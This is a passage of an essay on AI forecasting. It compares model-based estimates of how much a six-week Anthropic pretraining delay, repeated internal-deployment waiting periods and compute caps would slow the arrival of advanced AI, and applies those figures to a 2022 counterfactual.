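In the same essay, published in November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The AI Futures Project, which builds forecasting models of AI development, calculated how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days and adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher.

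Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days can both be right. A six-week delay matters a lot to Anthropic if a competitor is only a few months away, but it matters little to the field if research and development continues throughout. While the big training run waits, Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas and improve their methods, which will benefit the model they eventually train.

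Other results from the group's models show that the kind of delay matters more than its length:

- Lifland estimates that if AI companies waited 14 days before using each new model for their own research, and kept doing so, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. AI able to do nearly all office work would come about four weeks later.
- Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to study superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They found that a repeated 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Research would continue in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.
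- Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate a delay of about a year if companies could use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027.

A repeated two-week wait matters far more than a single six-week wait, and a cap that slows the research itself matters more than either.

Applying the group's figure to FTX gives a result close to the estimate from the common pool, but only by coincidence. Two to three days is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, and the same percentage of 2.5 months is about four or five days.

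In 2026 Anthropic postponed one training run but kept its staff and computers. With less money in 2022, it would have hired fewer people and rented fewer chips, which would have slowed the research itself, as Larsen and Dean's cap would. That would make the effect larger than 5 to 7 percent, but Anthropic was also a much smaller part of the field in 2022, which would make the effect smaller.

By 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Models of that process are of little use for 2022, when people did nearly all the research. They also assume everyone already knows that chatbots are a huge business. In November 2022, a rumor about one small lab was enough to change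 OpenAI's plans, so the effect of a delay at Anthropic depended heavily on whether it came before or after that rumor.
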